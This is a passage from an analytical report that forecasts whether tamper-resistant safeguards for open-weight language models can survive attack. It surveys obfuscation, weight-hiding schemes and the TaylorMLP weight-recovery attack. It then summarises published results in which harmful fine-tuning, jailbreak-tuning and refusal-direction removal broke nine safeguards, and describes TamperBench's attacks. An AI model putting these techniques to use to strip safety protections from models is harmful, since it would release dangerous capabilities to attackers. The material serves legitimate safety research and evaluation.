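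Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Many researchers tried to achieve this using new mathematical assumptions, but others broke several of those assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then showed how to do it for general circuits using four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

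The overhead of obfuscation is a serious obstacle. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early line of constructions turned a formula of size *s* into an obfuscated program of size about *s*^10.92, which later work reduced to *s*⁵. Ignoring constant factors, even the improved version would turn a formula of size 1,000 into a program of size 10¹⁵. Later constructions are smaller in theory, and *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one bottleneck, but another part of its method still accounts for most of the overhead. PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make this kind of obfuscation practical, lists its roadmap as 10% complete.

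Suppose obfuscation required no extra computation, and two models of the same size gave the same answer to every prompt, but only one contained hidden knowledge about making a weapon. An attacker who could extract the knowledge from the obfuscated version of that model could tell the two obfuscated models apart, which the guarantee rules out. But the guarantee applies only if the models agree on every prompt, so a single jailbreak that reveals the knowledge is enough to void it. A developer would therefore have to solve the input-space problem completely before obfuscation could provide this protection. Users would also lose ordinary access to the weights, including the ability to fine-tune them.

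### Hiding the weights from their user

Some developers have tried a way to let people run a model without seeing its weights that takes less computation. They convert the original weights W into a different form W′ and publish only W′. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what it would mean for such a scheme to be secure.

Their most basic requirement is that no efficient attacker can recover the original weights:

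Pr[ attacker(W′) ≈ W ] ≤ ε

Here ε is a negligible probability, not the perturbation budget. A second definition, for schemes that deliberately make the published version slow, requires that nobody can produce the same outputs with less computation. In the third, the attacker sees two sets of original weights trained on the same data and a release made from one of them, and should do no better than chance at guessing which set was used. Yang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a scheme that meets either the second or the third definition also meets the first.

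They then attacked a scheme called TaylorMLP, which hides the weights in some of a model's layers and can make the model up to eight times slower. It replaces each weight *w* with a series of coefficients. Two of them are

c₁ = w · f′(u) and c₂ = w · f″(u) / 2

where *f* is a known function in the network, f′ and f″ are its first and second derivatives, and *u* includes a value that the scheme keeps hidden. Dividing one coefficient by the other removes *w*:

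2c₂ / c₁ = f″(u) / f′(u)

The attacker can usually solve this for *u* and then calculate *w*. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights in six models, counting a weight as recovered if the error was below 1%. Recovering the weights of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics chip and cost about $0.22.

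The result is decisive for TaylorMLP, but it concerns a different goal from tamper resistance. In an ordinary open-weight release, W′ is W, and the weights are not secret. None of the three definitions covers harmful behavior. An attacker might fine-tune W′ directly or train a new model on its outputs, without recovering W. Showing that a scheme satisfies all three definitions would therefore not establish whether someone can make the released model dangerous. Yang and colleagues also consider the first definition too weak to represent security in practice and use it mainly to show that a scheme is insecure.

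### Keeping one part out of reach

Another approach is to protect only a small part of the model, such as the gradient-blocking layer in *Gradient Immunity*. The paper assumes that the developer has secured this layer, for example by encrypting it or merging it with nearby computations. Its threat model excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the layer, on the grounds that they would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

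Under those rules, fine-tuning reportedly didn't change the protected model's rate of harmful answers in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. On harmful requests from BeaverTails, for example, it raised an unprotected Llama model's rate from 3.5% to 78%, while the protected model stayed at 3.5%. But the developer had set the safeguard to block the gradient from every harmful example in a reference set, and the attacker's examples came from that set, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. On BeaverTails, the safeguard also blocked between a fifth and a third of safe examples.

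The excluded attacks matter more for an attacker who has the weights. The safeguard adds two layers to the model. One distorts the internal signal and blocks gradients, and the other reverses the distortion. Together they leave the outputs almost unchanged, so anyone who could remove both would have a fully capable model without the protection. To prevent this, the developer has to hide the two layers inside a computation that the attacker can inspect, which is very close to the problem Chow and colleagues faced with their key. *Gradient Immunity* discusses merging the layers with neighboring ones but doesn't report testing a finished version.

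A developer could avoid the hiding problem by running the protected part on its own servers or inside secure hardware. The user would then not possess the whole model, so the white-box record would not apply and the user would not meet the definition of a weight holder. A forecaster should judge separately whether the gradient-blocking works and whether the protected part stays protected. For a software-only release, the white-box record is mainly relevant to the second question.

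### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Software protection is the better match in terms of what the attacker can change. Someone cracking a program can modify the program, just as someone who has a model's weights can modify the model, whereas people attacking defenses for image classifiers had to leave the classifier unchanged.

In all three cases the defender publishes first, but software companies can release new versions later. Chow and colleagues suggest giving customers different versions of a program and replacing it over time, so that an attack prepared for one copy may not work on another. An open-weight developer usually publishes one file for everyone and cannot withdraw it, so one successful attack works on every copy.

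These options also affect how useful a delay is. If a pay-TV company replaces its keys every two weeks, a design that resists attack for 28 days is strong enough. Most of the 2017 entries would have been useless by that measure, since they didn't last a day. A tampered model stays useful to an attacker for as long as its abilities matter, so 28 days of resistance would help less. The delay could still give others time to prepare, or last until better open models make the old one less attractive.

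The comparison is weakest on what the defender is protecting. A cipher key is an exact secret, such as a random 128-bit number, so if a designer could hide it perfectly, an attacker couldn't get it from any other source. Many different sets of weights can produce the same capability, and an attacker can often teach it to the model again from outside data. In this respect, someone who holds the weights has an easier task than someone extracting a key, and even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop them from training another model on the same material.

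But a white-box program uses its key every time it runs, so its designer has to hide the key inside the program. A model developer can instead try to leave out information on how to make a weapon, because a language model can do most of its work without it. The white-box record is therefore a warning about safeguards that conceal something in the weights, but it is little evidence about models that never learned it.

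## How far should the old record move a forecast?

Several teams have now attacked tamper-resistant safeguards that other people designed, so forecasters no longer have to rely only on evidence from image classifiers or hidden keys. None of the nine safeguards in the table below held in every test. This record is short, but it already provides most of the evidence that forecasters would otherwise have taken from the old one, at least while the two agree.

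### Nine safeguards under attack

The table leaves out filtered pretraining data, which keeps knowledge out of the model rather than protecting knowledge already in it, and SpecDef, whose designers explained how to undo it. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1, but scores from different teams aren't comparable because the teams used different requests and judges.

| Safeguard | Tested by | Attack | Outcome |
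|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Qi and colleagues | The designers' own fine-tuning attack, with the examples shuffled | At two learning rates, the best of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one |
| TAR | Qi and colleagues | Three of the designers' fine-tuning attacks, with new random seeds | The best run of each attack passed 60% on WMDP-Bio |
| TAR | Hossain and colleagues | Nine kinds of attack, most with 40 settings each | Worst-case harmfulness of 0.76, against 0.88 without TAR |
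| SEAM | Kuo and colleagues | Removing a refusal direction | Harmful answers rose from 2% to 73% |
| Vaccine | Zloczower and colleagues | Three epochs of harmful fine-tuning | On Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 |
| VAA | Zloczower and colleagues | The same | Held on Zephyr, but not on three other models |
| SAM-unlearning | Zloczower and colleagues | The same | On Llama-3.1, ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model |
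| Booster | Zloczower and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | The same; nine kinds of attack | Within 0.013 of the unprotected Llama-3.1; within 0.04 of two unprotected models on average |
| CTRAP | Zloczower and colleagues | Three epochs of harmful fine-tuning | On Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, with some loss of capability |
| SDD | Zloczower and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | The same; nine kinds of attack | Much the same as Booster |

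The attackers don't seem to have chosen easy targets. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because their designers had defined their threat models clearly and said what would count as failure. If anything, that criterion favors more careful papers. Zloczower and colleagues chose six defenses to cover both main strategies they had identified.

### TamperBench

Most of these teams tested a few safeguards with one or two kinds of attack. Safeguard designers had been using such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare their results. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, released in February 2026, to run the same attacks and scoring on any open-weight model.

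Two of its nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmless text, as an ordinary user might. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples. One of these six translates the examples into French, and three add a jailbreak-style framing to them, a method called jailbreak-tuning. The ninth attack searches for a disruptive pattern in the model's internal representation of the prompt, without changing the weights. For each fine-tuning attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps (up to 1,024). The ninth attack took too much compute to repeat with different settings.

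From each set of runs, the team kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average harmfulness of 0.84. The worst attack on each unprotected model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached a harmfulness between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't protect a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.93 in a smaller trial after fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples.

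Five of the 21 were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as released by their designers. The February abstract named one of them, Triplet, as a leading defense. The revised paper calls it CRL and drops that description. CRL trains a model to represent different harmful prompts similarly, so that it can't give detailed answers to them. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attack, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL.

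TAR did better against malicious attackers. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, and after those attacks the model still refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the unprotected model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the unprotected model scored about 45%. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 24% when a judge model graded the answers by their content. Casper and colleagues describe a general pattern in which methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of a model's knowledge and fluency.

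This result is hard to interpret because the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score. For TAR, the limit rules out only tampered models that score below about 16%, on a test where guessing gives about 10%. The choice of judge also matters. With a smaller judge model that the team could run locally, TAR appeared to offer substantial protection: its average harmfulness under malicious attack was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the unprotected model.

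Hossain and colleagues applied seven safeguards to three models themselves, mostly using the designers' default settings. On two of the models, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune barely changed harmfulness under malicious attack. TAR lowered average harmfulness after attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. CTRL and T-Vaccine pushed the Llama models' general scores below 10%, but harmfulness after attack still averaged at least 0.70.

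Some of these failures may come from the re-implementation. The team raised SDD's learning rate to forty times the designers' value because the original rate had little effect, and they couldn't get RSN-Tune to help even with its designers' code. The results for TAR and CRL are more reliable, since the team also tested the designers' released models.

The most encouraging result comes from a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% of the examples harmful. Tuning Booster's settings to resist this attack reduced harmfulness afterward from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned safeguards did no better than the default ones, and every version had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Designers had built Booster and several of the other safeguards to resist weaker attackers, so a forecaster has to specify the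 attacker.

### A discounted base rate

A small calculation can show how much the old record adds to this evidence. It's only an illustration, because it treats every defense as either "held" or "broken" and reduces every difference between the two fields to one number.

Let *s* be the chance that the next safeguard holds. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, a forecaster considers every value of *s* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If *h* out of *n* comparable defenses then hold, the expected value of *s* becomes

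(1 + h) / (2 + n)

With no evidence, this is 50%. It moves toward the observed share as cases accumulate.

For the old record, take the three re-evaluations of image-era defenses from 2017, 2018 and 2020. They broke 10 of 10, 7 of 9 and 13 of 13, or 30 of 32 in all, which leaves two survivors. An old case is presumably worth less than a test of an actual tamper-resistant safeguard, so each one gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1. At *w* = 0.1, ten old cases count as much as one new one. The expected survival rate is then

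(1 + 2w) / (2 + 32w)

That comes to 50% if the forecaster ignores the old record (*w* = 0), 23% at *w* = 0.1 and 9% if old cases count in full (*w* = 1). Without other evidence, the forecast would depend almost entirely on the choice of *w*, and two reasonable people could reach very different forecasts.

Adding the nine directly tested safeguards, and counting all nine as broken, increases only the denominator:

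(1 + 2w) / (11 + 32w)

After nine direct failures, the forecast is 9.1% at *w* = 0, 8.5% at *w* = 0.1 and 7.0% at *w* = 1. The gap between ignoring the old record and accepting it in full has shrunk from 41 percentage points to about two, so the old record now makes little difference to the forecast.

The 9.1% figure is only a rough estimate. Because none of the nine survived, all of it comes from the assumption that every value of *s* was equally likely at the start. Starting with half a success and half a failure, another common choice, would give 5%. The spread around the 9.1% average is also wide. At *w* = 0, there is still a 5% chance that the true survival rate is above 26%.

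### Changing the count

The next table repeats the calculation under different assumptions. Every row except the first starts from the direct record and changes how it is counted.

| Assumption | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record only | 50.0% | 23.1% | 8.8% |
| Nine direct tests, none held | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| VAA and SEAM count as holding | 27.3% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| Only RepNoise and TAR count as tested | 25.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
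| The nine count as four independent cases | 16.7% | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| Three more safeguards are tested and hold | 28.6% | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| Seven more from TamperBench count as broken | 5.6% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

**What counts as failure.** VAA held on one of the four models, and only on a version that had already lost much of its capability. Counting this as a quarter of a success would raise the forecast at *w* = 0 only from 9.1% to 11.4%. SEAM's designers did not claim that it resists removal of a refusal direction. The rule that an attack must stay within the stated threat model therefore makes SEAM untested rather than successful. Kuo and colleagues also got harmful answers by fine-tuning it, but a harmfulness rate alone can't show whether the model stayed useful. The third row counts both defenses as full successes, so it is too generous.

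Read strictly, the rule excludes other cases besides SEAM. Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack on all six of their safeguards, regardless of the limits the designers had set, and used SAM-unlearning for a task it wasn't built for. That leaves RepNoise, which failed under nearly the same test its designers had used, and TAR, which didn't live up to its original claim. With only two direct cases, *w* matters again, and the forecast ranges from 25% to 8% depending on its value.

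The same leniency would have to apply to the old record. Attacks on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time, and Carlini and Wagner thought one of their ten detectors was not completely broken. If those two count as survivors and all nine new safeguards count as broken, the forecast at *w* = 1 rises from 7.0% to 11.6%. In that case, a forecaster who uses the old record is slightly more optimistic than one who ignores it.

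There is also a case for a lower forecast, because the two clear survivors from 2018 both used adversarial training, which depends on a fixed perturbation budget, and someone who holds the weights isn't bound by one. A forecaster who gives those two no weight but counts all thirty failures fully gets 2.4%. A single *w* can't express this weighting, because it discounts failures and successes equally.

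The formula treats the nine safeguards as independent, but several have a lot in common. One team tested six of them with the same data and training objective, so one unusual feature of that attack could affect all six results. In Zloczower and colleagues' classification, the nine safeguards use only four basic designs. If safeguards of the same design tend to succeed or fail together, nine failures may provide no more evidence than four. Counting them as four raises the forecast at *w* = 0 to 16.7% and leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 45%. The old cases also overlap, which is another reason to set *w* below 1.

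**Selective publication.** As with image defenses, failed attacks may go unpublished. Three unpublished failures would change the calculation exactly as three new defense successes would, so the sixth row covers both. The published papers report some partial successes, including VAA on Zephyr, and TamperBench would have been worth publishing whether or not the safeguards held. A large number of unpublished successes is therefore less likely, but there could still be three.

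Selection may also have made the forecast too high. TamperBench includes seven safeguards outside the nine, and none held up. Counting them all would lower the forecast to about 6% at any value of *w*. But CRL's designers meant it to stop prompts and attacks on internal representations, and RSN-Tune's designers were concerned with harmless fine-tuning. Counting those two as failed attempts to resist malicious fine-tuning would be unfair.

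So the old record has little influence only while the two records agree. If the next three safeguards held, ignoring the old cases would give a forecast of 29%, while counting them in full would give 13%. The forecast that counted them in full would be slow to reflect the field's improvement, because 32 old cases would still outweigh twelve new ones. A small *w* avoids most of this problem. With *w* at 0.1, the forecast after the same three successes would be 24%.

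### Broken, but at what cost?

These percentages concern whether a safeguard holds, not how much work it takes to break one. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps of fine-tuning is far more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. In the calculation above, each would count as one failure.

TamperTest multiplies safety (the error rate on WMDP-Bio) by capability (the average score on three general tests) at regular checkpoints during the attack, then takes the area under the resulting curve. For example, two models might both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, with safety at 0.75 until the safeguard fails and 0.35 afterwards. Averaged over the run, the model whose safeguard lasts 400 steps scores 0.40, and the one whose safeguard lasts 50 steps scores 0.23.

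This is more informative than a verdict of "broken", but it doesn't isolate what the safeguard contributes. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special protection against tampering, had the highest score of the eleven models, 0.358. A Llama 3 model with a safeguard called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, just above the 0.316 of an unprotected Llama 3.1. Because the two base models differ and each test used only 100 questions, that difference is weak evidence about the safeguard's effect. TAR came last, at 0.145, because its capability was so low.

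Few of the nine tests report enough detail to work out how much a safeguard adds to an attacker's training steps or spending. The old record can't fill that gap because accuracy within a perturbation budget can't be converted into either. Carlini and Wagner's measurements of how much more an attacker had to change an image come closest, but a larger change doesn't in itself take more computation or money.

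A forecast of 9% could therefore be right whether most new safeguards add nothing or most make an attack twenty times as expensive and still count as broken. Qi and colleagues allow that the methods they defeated may raise attackers' costs in some cases. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded from their work on TAR that progress on tamper resistance is tractable. A high failure rate doesn't contradict them, because safeguards can become more expensive to break even if all of them are eventually broken.

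In the retraining tests by Rosati and colleagues, TAR made attacks at the higher learning rates take roughly four to seven times as many steps. If the same factor applied to the three-epoch attack on Llama 3.1, which takes less than an hour and a half on one chip, the attacker would need at most about ten and a half hours.
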